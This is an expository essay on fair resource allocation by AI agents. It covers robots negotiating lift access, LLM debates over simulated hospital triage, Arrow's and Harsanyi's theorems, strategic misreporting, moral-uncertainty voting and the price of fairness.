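In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues have robots negotiate with each other on behalf of the people they are helping. In their main example, two robots taking passengers in wheelchairs through an airport reach a lift with room for only one of them. One passenger, Alice, has an injured leg and a fear of flying. The other, Bob, is elderly, and his flight is about to leave.

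Each passenger has an ethical profile, which grades how strongly they feel people in various conditions should go first. Alice gives 2 to elderly people, 3 to injured people and 5 to people in an emergency. When her robot receives an offer, it adds up her grades for the conditions the other robot has disclosed, then subtracts her grades for her own conditions. It gives way only if the result is above zero.

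Alice's own conditions add up to 4. Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly, which scores 2 − 4 = −2, so Alice's robot refuses and replies that she is injured. Bob's robot refuses in turn and adds that he is about to miss his flight. The offer now scores 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, and Alice's robot lets Bob go first. The robots disclose one condition at a time to reveal no more than necessary. If both run out of conditions without agreeing, they use a default rule such as first come, first served.

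Like the sale of good 3, this procedure avoids comparing one person's scale with another's, since Alice's robot uses only Alice's grades. But it assumes that her grades can be added up. She gives 2 to elderly people, 2 to people travelling with a pet and 3 to people with an injured leg, like herself. If she had no fear of flying, her robot would let an elderly passenger with a dog (2 + 2) go ahead of her (3), and she might not agree with that.

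The researchers invented ten users, with profiles based on 17 possible reasons for giving way. Using two real robots, they ran each of the 45 possible pairs of users four times in an airport and four times in a hospital. Each pair got the same result in all four runs at each place. The robots agreed for 35 pairs (77.8%) at the airport and 33 (73.3%) at the hospital, and the result differed between the two places for 16 pairs. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average.

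All the results matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles. This is good evidence that the software follows its rule, but not that real passengers would accept the outcomes, because none took part. The software had to use the default rule for about a quarter of the pairs.

Which robot started also made no difference in the tests, but it would matter if each person thought the other should go first. Suppose Alice is injured and thinks elderly people should go before injured ones, while Bob is elderly and thinks the reverse. If Bob's robot makes the first offer, Alice's accepts and Bob takes the lift. If Alice's robot starts, Bob's accepts and Alice takes it. In such cases, a coin toss would be a fairer way to choose which robot starts.

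The procedure also rewards stubbornness. A passenger who gives 0 to every condition but their own will never give way, because no offer can score above zero. They will either win or fall back on first come, first served. Passengers also report many of their own conditions through an app, so they could claim an injury they don't have. Memon and colleagues built the system to respect people's preferences, and it respects selfish preferences as much as generous ones, so generous passengers wait longer.

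### Debates over hospital patients

The robots exchange only lists of conditions. Language models can also give reasons, which might persuade the other side to change its proposal. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tests this in simulated hospital triage and concludes that fairness can emerge from debate even when neither agent's own allocation is fair.

They generated 50 groups of eight patients who differed in age, gender, race, social status, medical condition and chance of survival. The hospital had too few resources for everyone. In the standard version, it had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots, 80 nursing hours and limited stocks of two medicines. Two agents debated for three rounds, each proposing and justifying a full allocation in every round.

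One agent received passages from a philosophical work on one of six ethical frameworks, such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* or Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Its partner was either neutral, with no ethical guidance, or biased, with instructions to favour white, male, young and wealthy patients and citizens, even over patients with greater medical need. The 50 groups, six frameworks and two kinds of partner gave 600 debates. The researchers used two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and did not report separate results for each.

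The main measure is the share of a patient's needs that an allocation meets. The table gives this share for the worst-off patient, averaged over the groups. It covers five frameworks because the paper's main results omit the libertarian one. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and care ethics emphasises dependency and vulnerability.

| Framework given to the first agent | First agent, neutral partner | Neutral partner | First agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
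|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

These are scores for each agent's own proposals. To show that debate produces a fair joint allocation, the researchers would need to score that allocation and compare it with what each agent proposed before the debate. The published averages include neither the joint score nor the comparison. When a Rawlsian agent faced a biased one, one proposal met 59% of the worst-off patient's needs and the other met 6%, and the debate didn't settle which proposal the hospital would adopt.

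The biased partner may also have worsened the first agent's proposals. Under all five frameworks, the worst-off patient in those proposals did worse with a biased partner than with a neutral one. Chaki and colleagues interpret this in the Rawlsian case as a compromise the first agent made while trying to correct its partner, but the partner's own score of 0.061 shows little correction.

The biased agent became less biased in some debates but not in others. In one debate, it initially gave four patients nothing, but by the third round it offered one of them 5 units of medicine and 5 nursing hours. The other agent had first proposed 15 units, 10 hours and surgery for the same patient. Chaki and colleagues describe the overall effect as "mitigation rather than conversion", which fits the evidence better than their claim about emergent fairness.

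The measure also exaggerates such concessions, because it counts a need as fully met when any amount of the resource is given. If the patient needed medicine, nursing and surgery, the biased agent's change raised their score from 0 to two thirds, although they would get only a third of the medicine and half of the nursing first proposed.

Token amounts can produce very high scores. In the paper's sample group, five patients need intensive care and there are three beds. An allocator could give the beds to the three patients with the fewest other needs, hand out the ventilators and surgery slots, and give everyone who needs medicine or nursing a single unit. The worst-off patient would get one hour of nursing a week and still score 0.75, which is higher than any average in the table.

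A separate measure, the Gini coefficient of nursing hours, does take amounts into account. In the Rawlsian debates with a biased partner, it was 0.33 for the Rawlsian agent's proposals and 0.47 for the partner's, so the partner's were more unequal on this measure too. However, equal nursing hours aren't necessarily fair to patients with unequal needs.

The expected survival scores are also hard to reconcile with the study's design. Each score is the sum of the patients' survival chances, after multiplying each chance by the share of that patient's needs met. Chaki and colleagues say they drew each chance uniformly between 0 and 1, so the eight patients' chances should add up to about 4 on average. Even meeting every need couldn't raise the average score much above 4, yet all 20 reported averages lie between 4.27 and 5.54.

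Giving an agent an ethical theory also may not make it a reliable advocate for that theory. With a neutral partner, the egalitarian, prioritarian and care-ethics agents all did more for the worst-off patient than the agent given Rawls's theory, even though that theory gives priority to the worst-off. The prioritarian agent also beat the utilitarian one on expected survival.

In the one debate that the paper sets out in full, a utilitarian agent and a neutral partner had 45 units of one medicine to allocate. The utilitarian's first proposal used exactly 45. Both agents then kept adding medicine for some patients without taking enough from others, and their final proposals used 50 and 53 units. The share of needs met for the worst-off patient fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Chaki and colleagues present this as a negative example and call for enforcing the limits. A simple filter could have rejected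 both final proposals, but it couldn't have determined whose medicine to cut.

Chaki and colleagues attribute the lack of convergence to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods of combining people's rankings. For the debates with a biased partner, a simpler explanation is that the partner was instructed to be biased and mostly followed its instructions.

### Unequal bargaining power

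Even if both agents bargain honestly and well, the result depends on what each would have if the talks failed. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard account of what two bargainers should agree on, selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over these fallbacks. If both agents in the three-good example would otherwise get nothing, it selects (80, 40), where the product is 80 × 40 = 3,200.

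Now suppose agent 2 could get goods worth 10 elsewhere if there were no deal. Its gain from (80, 40) is then 30, so the product of the gains is 80 × 30 = 2,400. The product for (45, 65) is 45 × 55 = 2,475, so the solution now gives good 3 to agent 2. Agent 2 gets more because it has a better alternative to a deal, even though neither agent's need for the three goods has changed. People who are already well off usually have better alternatives.

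Initial ownership matters in the same way. In the sale of good 3, agent 2 owned the good and the agents ended with utilities of (50, 70). If agent 1 had owned it first, the agents would not have traded it, because agent 2 would pay at most 25 and agent 1 would want at least 35. The utilities would have stayed at (80, 40). Agent 1 ends up with good 3 either way, but agent 2 is 30 points better off if it owned the good first. Voluntary trade leaves both agents better off than they were before it, but it does not make the initial allocation fair.

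Designers can partly address this by choosing the fallback that applies when agents fail to agree. First come, first served favours whichever robot reaches the lift first, so a passenger who expects to arrive first loses little by being stubborn. If the fallback were a coin toss, arriving early would bring no advantage, although stubborn passengers would still do better than generous ones.

Differences in ability are harder to correct. A wealthy patient's agent might run on a better model, know more about the hospital's stocks or find arguments that a cheaper agent would miss. RobEthiChor limits this advantage because a robot accepts or refuses an offer based on a calculated score, which persuasive wording can't change. An open debate doesn't have this protection. Chaki and colleagues varied their agents' instructions and reading material but didn't test a stronger model against a weaker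 one, so their results don't show how much a better advocate would gain.

A hospital could give every patient the same model and the same information. That would remove the most obvious inequality between the agents, but some patients would still be better than others at telling their agent what they need.

### Stakeholders with no agent

In the hospital debates, no agent represented any of the eight patients. Both agents proposed allocations for everyone, so if they had agreed, the agreement would have been between two allocators. The argument that people should accept an outcome because their side had a fair hearing wouldn't apply to any of the patients.

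When agents do represent people, they can reach a deal at the expense of someone who has no agent. If a third person valued good 3 at 60, agent 2's sale to agent 1 would still make both agents better off, and neither would have a reason to mention the third person. At the airport, a traveller on crutches who has no robot has no part in the negotiation over the lift, whatever Alice and Bob think about injured people.

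Appointing an agent for the missing party helps if someone can say what that party wants. This is fairly easy for a traveller on crutches, harder for an unconscious patient, and harder still for future patients who will need whatever the hospital has left. In the last two cases, whoever instructs the agent is deciding on the patients' behalf.

Rules can protect absent parties more simply. Memon and colleagues' robots must follow the accepted ethical rules of the place they work in and negotiate only over what those rules leave open. A hospital could likewise reserve one scanner hour a day for emergencies and let agents negotiate over the rest. The hospital would have to set that rule itself, because each negotiating agent would gain from having one more hour to share.

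## Whether different people's preferences can be compared and combined

When agent 1 bought good 3 from agent 2, neither had to compare their own utility with the other's. An allocator that adds up utilities, or looks for the smallest one, does have to compare them. If it can't, it has only each person's own ranking of the options, and a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows how little anyone can do with rankings alone.

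### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a panel of three has to rank three allocations of the three goods: (80, 40), (45, 65) and (45, 40), the last of which leaves good 3 unallocated. Anna cares about total utility. Ben cares about the worst-off agent and breaks ties in favour of the smaller gap between the agents. Carol wants no envy and breaks ties by total utility.

| Panel member | First | Second | Third |
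|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (80, 40) | (45, 65) | (45, 40) |
| Ben | (45, 65) | (45, 40) | (80, 40) |
| Carol | (45, 40) | (80, 40) | (45, 65) |

Two of the three prefer (80, 40) to (45, 65), two prefer (45, 65) to (45, 40), and two prefer (45, 40) to (80, 40). Whatever the panel picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

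- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Ordering*: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties but without cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
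- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

With at least two people and three options, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition. The Borda rule, which combined the stakeholders' models at 412 Food Rescue, fails the independence condition. It gives each allocation three points on the panel's rankings. If Ben moved (45, 40) from second place to last, (80, 40) would have four points and beat (45, 65), which would still have three. The result would change even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two against each other.

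Independence is more restrictive than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which it stops a method from favouring envy-free allocations. Whether an allocation is envy-free depends on whether either agent would rather swap bundles. But under independence, a method comparing two allocations must ignore preferences about any third, including the one a swap would produce. Universal domain, which requires a method to handle every possible combination of preferences, can also be excessive, as Arrow accepted. For example, a method for dividing a pie among selfish people needn't handle people who want a smaller piece. But people's rankings still vary when there are several different goods, and versions of the theorem hold under weaker conditions than universal domain.

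The theorem's largest restriction is that its inputs are only rankings. A ranking can show that agent 2 prefers (45, 65) to (80, 40), but not that agent 2 would gain 25 and agent 1 would lose 35. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility remains even when each person has a utility scale, if the scales can't be compared with each other. If they can be compared, both the sum and maximin satisfy all five conditions, restated for utilities. The theorem is therefore not an objection to either formula if its defenders can justify the comparisons it requires.

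### What the theorem means for debating agents

Chaki and colleagues, who ran the triage debates, infer from Arrow's theorem that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair outcome. This doesn't follow, because their own scores for the worst-off patient and for expected survival depend on comparing or adding up different patients' results, which Arrow's framework excludes. If those comparisons are legitimate, a protocol could guarantee the best outcome on either score by letting the agents debate and then having a program calculate the answer. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such a protocol, although the calculation would make the debate pointless.

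Debate can also change the rankings. Suppose the others persuade Carol to care only about the gap between the agents, which is 40 at (80, 40), 20 at (45, 65) and 5 at (45, 40). She would then rank (45, 40) first, (45, 65) second and (80, 40) last, and a majority would prefer (45, 65) to either of the other options. If the options can be arranged along a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting with an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after group discussion are consistent with discussion producing such preferences, though the evidence is still limited.

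A simpler reason debaters with different ethical theories may never agree is that their theories can require different allocations. Chaki and colleagues describe a cake to be shared among six people. Alex enjoys each extra slice more than the last, so giving Alex the whole cake produces the highest total utility. Eli doesn't like cake but values being included, and has zero utility without a slice, so maximin requires giving Eli some. The two standards conflict even though everyone's utility is known and comparable, so Arrow's theorem can't explain the disagreement.

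### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

If utilities are comparable, someone still has to choose a formula. The economist John Harsanyi argued for the sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His argument starts from choices between gambles and makes three assumptions:

1. Each person values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
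2. The collective ranking values gambles in the same way, with a collective utility for each outcome.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the collective ranking.

A coin toss between (80, 40) and (45, 65) gives the agents expected utilities of 62.5 and 52.5. Both agents are indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome of (62.5, 52.5), so by the third assumption the two have the same collective value. By the second assumption, the value of the toss is halfway between the values of (80, 40) and (45, 65), so the value of (62.5, 52.5) must be as well. The same reasoning applies to every gamble, and only a weighted sum of the utilities always satisfies this condition. Maximin, which values an outcome by its smallest utility, gives (62.5, 52.5) a value of 52.5, but halfway between its values for the other two outcomes is 42.5. Multiplying the utilities also fails,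 because it gives 3,281 when the halfway value is 3,062.5.

Harsanyi's argument doesn't determine the weights. Suppose a unit for agent 2 counts as much as w units for agent 1. The weighted sum is highest at (80, 40) when w is between 0.5 and about 1.29, and at (35, 75) from there to 1.4. Above 1.4, it is highest when agent 2 gets everything. No value of w makes it highest at (45, 65), so someone who thinks that is the right allocation has to reject at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

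Harsanyi got equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming either agent and would take on that agent's tastes. The observer's expected utility is 60 from (80, 40) and 55 from (45, 65), so the observer picks the first. Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought that people would judge each option by its worst position. In Harsanyi's version, the observer has to compare life as agent 1 with life as agent 2, so the argument presupposes comparisons between people and can't justify them.

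The economist Peter Diamond objected that the second assumption cannot account for the fairness of a coin toss. If giving a kidney to either of two patients would be equally good, the assumption implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the kidney to one of them. A defender can reply that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes with different utilities, but then the allocator needs utilities for procedures as well as for who gets the kidney.

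Sen raised a different problem. Harsanyi's utilities describe how a person chooses between gambles, and treating them as a measure of how well off the person is requires a further assumption. Two patients might benefit equally from treatment but have different utilities because one is more cautious.

### Which comparisons each formula needs

Sen distinguishes several kinds of comparison between people. Comparing *levels* means judging whether agent 1 is better off than agent 2. Comparing *units* means judging how large agent 1's loss is relative to agent 2's gain. Comparing with *zero* means judging whether someone is above or below a line that means the same for everyone.

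The three-good example shows what goes wrong without them. Suppose someone doubles all of agent 2's numbers, to 70, 80 and 50. This doesn't change its preferences, just as measuring a table in centimetres instead of inches doesn't change its length. But agent 2's number for every good is now higher than agent 1's, so the utilitarian rule gives agent 2 everything, for a total of 200.

Doubling agent 2's numbers has the opposite effect on maximin, which used to give agent 2 goods 2 and 3. Agent 2 now gets 80 from good 2 alone, so maximin gives the other two goods to agent 1, for utilities of (80, 80). The Nash rule picks this division both before and after the change, because doubling agent 2's numbers doubles the product of utilities for every division. The rule depends only on proportional changes in utility. Moving good 3 to agent 2 would multiply agent 1's utility by 0.56 and agent 2's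 by 1.63, whatever the units, and the product of these factors is below 1.

| Rule | What must be meaningful | A change in agent 2's numbers that alters the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Units across people | Doubling them |
| Maximin | Levels across people | Doubling them, or adding 10 to its utility from every allocation |
| Nash | Each person's own zero, and proportions above it | Subtracting 10 from its utility from every allocation |
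| Alpha-fairness with α = 3 | Levels, units and zero across people | Doubling them, or adding 10 to its utility from every allocation |
| Number of people below a floor | Which side of the floor each person is on | Any change that moves agent 2 across the floor |

The Nash rule's independence of scale is a drawback if the doubled numbers reflect a real difference, such as agent 2 representing a patient in much greater pain, because the doubling does not affect the allocation. The rule also requires a zero point for each agent, and the choice of zero can change the allocation. In the bargaining example, a fallback worth 10 to agent 2 was enough to change who got good 3.

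Better comparisons don't settle which formula to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers about the case where both levels and units are comparable. They add a few conditions to Arrow's, including equal treatment of everyone and a requirement that people with nothing at stake make no difference. The only rules left are the sum, with some freedom over ties, and a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. Even with full agreement about the numbers, then, Anna and Ben can continue their argument. (The generalised Gini function drops out because someone with nothing at stake can still change the others' ranks, and so their weights.)

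A common way to connect the scales is to make everyone's values add up to 100, as in the three-good example. This assumes that getting all the goods would be equally good for everyone, which is doubtful when people have different tastes. It would treat a person who is happy with cheap food as no better off than one who is satisfied only by caviar, if each gets their favourite. Resources are easier to compare than feelings. A hospital can count hours of nursing, but someone still has to judge whether an hour matters as much to one patient as to another.

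### When agents misreport

Fixing the total at 100 stops agent 2 from gaining by doubling its numbers, but agent 2 can still gain by moving points from one good to another. Suppose it reports 46, 30 and 24 instead of its true values of 35, 40 and 25, while agent 1 reports truthfully. Under the utilitarian rule, agent 2 now gets good 1, because its 46 is more than agent 1's 45, and keeps good 2, because its 30 is still more than agent 1's 20. Its true utility rises from 40 to 75, and agent 1's falls from 80 to 35.

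The Nash rule selects the same allocation. On the reported values, giving agent 2 goods 1 and 2 yields a product of 35 × 76 = 2,660, compared with 2,530 for the next best allocation.

Under maximin, this lie would leave agent 2 with only good 1, worth 35 to it, instead of the 65 it would get by being honest. But agent 1 could gain by reporting values of 35, 30 and 35. No single good then seems to be worth much to it, so maximin gives it goods 1 and 3, and its utility rises from 45 to 80. Agents can also manipulate turn-taking, even though they don't report any numbers. If agent 2 goes first, it can take good 1, let agent 1 take good 3, and then take good 2, its favourite. It ends up with 75, compared with 65 if it had taken good 2 first.

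Lying is risky for an agent that doesn't know the other's values. If agent 1's true values were 47, 32 and 21, agent 2's false report of 46, 30 and 24 would reduce its own utility under the utilitarian rule from 65 to 25. Human voters often lack the information and computing power to misreport well, but software agents that meet repeatedly and keep records may have both.

A method is *truthful* if no agent can gain by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to methods that always pick a single winner, when at least three options can win and people may have any rankings. Under any such method, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by lying. Truthfulness is easier to achieve when dividing goods among selfish agents, because many rankings can't occur.

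Payments do much to discourage lying. Suppose each agent must pay whatever its presence costs the other. If agent 2 is honest, it gets good 2, worth 40 to it, and pays the 20 that agent 1 would have got from that good, for a net gain of 20. If it lies, it gets goods worth 75 but pays 20 + 45 = 65, for a net gain of 10. But this method requires measuring utility in money, and a public hospital can't auction its beds to patients.

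Without payments, a designer can still get honest reports by limiting how much the reports affect the outcome. For example, agent 1 could choose either good 1 or both goods 2 and 3, and agent 2 would get whatever is left. Agent 1 then has no reason to lie, and agent 2's report has no effect. But agent 1 takes goods 2 and 3, which gives agent 1 a utility of 55 and agent 2 a utility of 35. Both would have been better off with utilities of 80 and 40, respectively.

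If the goods are divisible, splitting each one equally is truthful and envy-free, and gives each agent 50. However, each would get 57.5 if they split only good 1 and each took whichever of the other two goods it valued more.

Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel designed a more responsive mechanism for divisible goods. It finds the allocation with the highest product of utilities, then withholds part of each agent's bundle. The withheld goods are wasted, and this loss replaces payment. In the example, the allocation with the highest product gives agent 1 a utility of about 65.7 and agent 2 about 51.1. Agent 2 could have had 100 if agent 1 were absent, so agent 1 keeps 51.1% of its bundle. By the same reasoning, agent 2 keeps 65.7%. Both end up with a utility of about 33.6, which is worse than an equal split.

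The mechanism guarantees every agent at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its utility in the highest-product allocation. No truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of that utility. Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that when three or more agents can each receive at most one object, no truthful mechanism is both Pareto efficient and certain to give equal utility to agents with identical preferences. Without payments, a designer usually has to give up some truthfulness, efficiency or fairness.

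### Combining ethical theories

The problem of scale also arises for a designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Suppose the designer is 60% confident that an allocator should maximise total utility and 40% confident that it should keep a promise to give good 3 to agent 2. Under the first theory, (80, 40) scores 120 and (45, 65), which keeps the promise, scores 110. Neither theory determines how many points a kept promise should score on the same scale, but the choice can change the result. If a kept promise scores 1 and a broken one 0, the confidence-weighted average favours (80, 40) by 72 to 66.4. If a kept promise scores 100, the average favours (45, 65) by 106 to 72.

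In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) propose that each ethical theory should have influence in proportion to the designer's confidence in it, regardless of the size of its scores. They treat the theories as voters and develop two voting methods for learning agents.

In *Nash voting*, which is not the Nash welfare rule, every theory gets the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. A separate learning program casts each theory's votes and is trained to get the best results by that theory's standard. Confidence in the theory multiplies its votes. The programs learn to vote tactically, which causes two problems. Suppose one theory scores three options at 100, 90 and 0, while the other scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The middle option seems a good compromise, but it can't win because each program spends its votes on the option its theory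 scores highest. The method can also ignore stakes. If there is only one decision, a theory that counts a life as at risk has no more votes to spend than one that counts the difference between the options as trivial. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that it was often difficult to get training to reach a stable result.

*Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating votes directly from the theories' scores, which a program can access even though a person could hide theirs. For a single decision, it subtracts each theory's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that all theories have the same spread. For a series of decisions, it uses the average variance over the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when more is at stake according to that theory.

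Variance voting can depend on irrelevant options. If (80, 40) and (45, 65) are the only two, each theory's scores become +1 and −1, and (80, 40) wins by 60% to 40%. Now add (45, 40), which breaks the promise and has the lowest total:

| Allocation | Vote for total utility | Vote for the promise | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 40) | 1.02 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| (45, 65) | 0.34 | 1.41 | **0.77** |
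| (45, 40) | −1.36 | −0.71 | −1.10 |

The new option changes the winner to (45, 65), though neither theory favours it. Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting more resistant to such effects, but they suspect it can select an option that every theory ranks below another. This is Arrow's theorem applied to theories instead of people. A common scale is even less likely for theories than for patients, who at least have similar bodies and lives.

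### What the four views must assume

Optimisers need the most comparisons. Maximising the sum of utilities requires comparing the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss, and maximin requires judging who is worse off. The Nash rule avoids both comparisons, but its users must accept that doubling one person's utility makes up for halving another's, however much pain or pleasure is involved.

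People who prefer rules can often avoid comparing different people's preferences. Rules about conduct don't require such comparisons, and neither do envy-freeness and maximin shares, although these two depend on honest valuations. A utility floor does require them, because a floor of 45 protects two people equally only if 45 means the same for both.

Surveys leave the comparisons to the respondents. Someone who says that a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 70-year-old has weighed one patient's claim against the other's. But respondents disagree, so the designer has to combine their views. Adding up their scores assumes that the scores share a unit, and combining only their rankings is limited by Arrow's theorem. Counting every answer equally, as the first kidney study did, gives a firm conviction no more weight than a passing preference. Giving firm convictions more weight is hard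 when people's answers to close questions change from one session to the next.

Negotiators can agree to a deal without comparing the preferences of the people they represent, but someone has to decide what happens if they don't agree. If two patients' agents can't agree on who gets an hour on a scanner, a coin toss gives each patient an equal chance, which is fair only if their needs are about equal. A rule that gives the hour to the sicker patient requires someone to compare how sick the two patients are.

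## How much efficiency fairness costs

An allocator that has to be fair may have to settle for a smaller total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, express the loss as a share of the largest total available:

price of fairness = (largest total utility − total utility of the fair allocation) / largest total utility.

In the three-good example, the largest total is 120. Maximin selects (45, 65), which has a total of 110, a loss of 10/120, or 8.3%. Envy-freeness requires leaving good 3 unallocated. The best envy-free allocation, (45, 40), has a total of 85, a loss of 35/120, or 29.2%. It also gives the worst-off agent 40, compared with 45 under maximin. The Nash rule loses no efficiency here because it selects (80, 40), which reaches the largest total.

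Much of this cost arises because the goods can't be split. If they could, agent 1 would take good 3, agent 2 would take good 2, and the two would share good 1 in a proportion that depends on the standard:

| Standard | Utilities, whole goods | Price | Utilities, divisible goods | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest product | (80, 40) | 0% | (65.7, 51.1) | 2.6% |
| Highest minimum | (45, 65) | 8.3% | (57.5, 57.5) | 4.2% |
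| Envy-freeness | (45, 40) | 29.2% | (67.1, 50) | 2.4% |

The efficiency lost to fairness also depends on the scale of each agent's numbers. Doubling agent 2's numbers raises the largest total to 200 and changes maximin's choice to (80, 80). Maximin's total is then 20% below the largest, compared with 8.3% before the doubling.

### How high the price can go

Bertsimas and colleagues prove upper limits for two standards. *Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the utilities, like the Nash rule, and is not the same as proportionality. *Max-min fairness* maximises the smallest utility, then the second smallest, and so on. With n agents, the price is at most

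- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness;
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

| Agents | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 25 | 64% | 85% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

These limits assume that the allocator knows everyone's utilities and that every agent has the same highest achievable utility, as in the three-good example. They also assume that any average of two achievable outcomes is achievable, which holds if the goods are suitably divisible, or if the allocator can use lotteries and counts expected utilities. The max-min limit is exact for every n, and the proportional limit when n is a square number. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) claims exact limits for the remaining values of n and for agents with unequal highest utilities.

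Without the assumption about averages, the efficiency loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even with two agents. Suppose an allocator must choose between three plans, with utilities of (100, 1), (1, 100) and (2, 2). Maximin selects (2, 2), which gives a total utility of 4 instead of 101, a loss of 96%. If the allocator can toss a coin between the first two plans, each agent's expected utility is 50.5 and there is no efficiency loss.

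A shared computer shows why the limits rise with the number of agents. Suppose 100 people each have a job to run, and each person's utility is the fraction of the time their job runs. Ten jobs are light and can all run at once, while the other 90 each need the whole machine. Running only the light jobs gives the highest total utility, 10. Maximizing the product of the utilities instead requires running the light jobs together for 10% of the time and each heavy job for 1%. The total is then 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, which is 81% below the maximum and the largest possible loss under this rule for 100 people. For max-min fairness, the worst mix is 50 light jobs and 50 heavy ones. Each job then runs for 1/51 of the time, and the total is 96% below the maximum.

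Fairness reduces efficiency this much only because some people's jobs use far more of the machine than others'. If all 100 jobs were heavy, the total would be 1 however the allocator divided the time. If they were all light, they could all run all the time. Fairness would not reduce efficiency in either case.

### Typical prices

A worst-case limit is therefore a poor guide to how much efficiency a particular system will lose to fairness. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a budget can be divided between two projects. One project is worth 1 to a single agent and nothing to the rest, while the other is worth nothing to that agent and 1/n to each of the rest, where n is the number of agents. With 100 agents, the projects are worth 1 and 0.99 in total, so maximising the total leaves 99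 agents with nothing. Splitting the budget equally guarantees every agent half of the most they could have got and lowers the total by only 0.5%.

In a kidney exchange, fairness reduces the number of transplants only when helping one patient breaks up a larger set of swaps. Suppose three patient–donor pairs can exchange in a cycle, and a fourth, hard-to-match patient can swap with only one of them. Putting that patient first means two transplants instead of three, a loss of one third. But if this is the only such conflict in a pool where 60 patients would otherwise get a kidney, the loss for the whole pool is 1/60, or 1.7%.

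In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, survey-based priorities had almost no effect on the number of transplants, but only because the algorithm used them solely to break ties. The result doesn't show how many transplants would be lost by putting hard-to-match patients first when that lowers the total.

### DECAF: measuring the trade-off in learning agents

When agents learn by trial and error, designers usually can't calculate the price in advance. They can measure it by varying how much weight the system gives to fairness. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, study systems in which each agent estimates the long-term value of its possible actions. A central program then chooses one action per agent, within the available resources, to maximise

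(1 − β) × total utility + β × fairness.

Their main measure of fairness is the negative variance of the agents' accumulated utilities, so more equal outcomes score higher. The weight β sets the balance between total utility and equality, from only total utility at β = 0 to only equality at β = 1.

In the three-good example, (80, 40) has a variance of 400 and (45, 65) has a variance of 100, so the program switches from the first to the second when β passes 0.03. If it can leave goods unallocated, it discards good 3 when β passes 0.21, leaving utilities of (45, 40). Above 0.71 it chooses (35, 35), which is equal but worse for both agents. These thresholds depend on the units. If utilities were ten times larger, the first switch would come at 0.003, because variance grows with the square of the utilities. A value of β that works in one system may therefore be far too high or too low in another.

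Kumar and Yeoh trained agents in three ways. The joint method learns a single estimate of the weighted mixture. The split method learns utility and fairness separately, so an operator can change β later without retraining. The fair-only method adds a fairness estimate to an existing utility estimate. They tested all three in five environments:

- **Matthew:** ten agents collect resources that make them larger and faster, so early winners tend to keep winning.
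- **Plant:** five agents gather different combinations of resources to build units, and some need harder combinations than others.
- **Job:** four agents move around a grid where only one square pays.
- **JobAlloc:** four agents compete for one job without a grid, and the holder must leave before another can take over.
- **BiasedDM:** five agents compete for one resource per step, which is worth 0.2 to the decision-maker if agent 1 gets it, rising to 1.0 for agent 5.

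The table compares the three methods with two earlier ones. In FEN, each agent learns when to act selfishly and when to act fairly. SOTO trains agents on a social welfare function, here the generalised Gini function. Each cell gives, in order, the total utility, the smallest individual result and the variance. In BiasedDM, the last two refer to shares of the resource.

| Environment | Joint | Split | Fair-only | FEN | SOTO |
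|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew | 140.0 / 3.64 / 26.95 | 108.1 / 8.86 / 1.28 | 85.5 / 5.09 / 5.17 | 47.4 / 0.36 / 45.90 | 43.0 / 1.69 / 3.32 |
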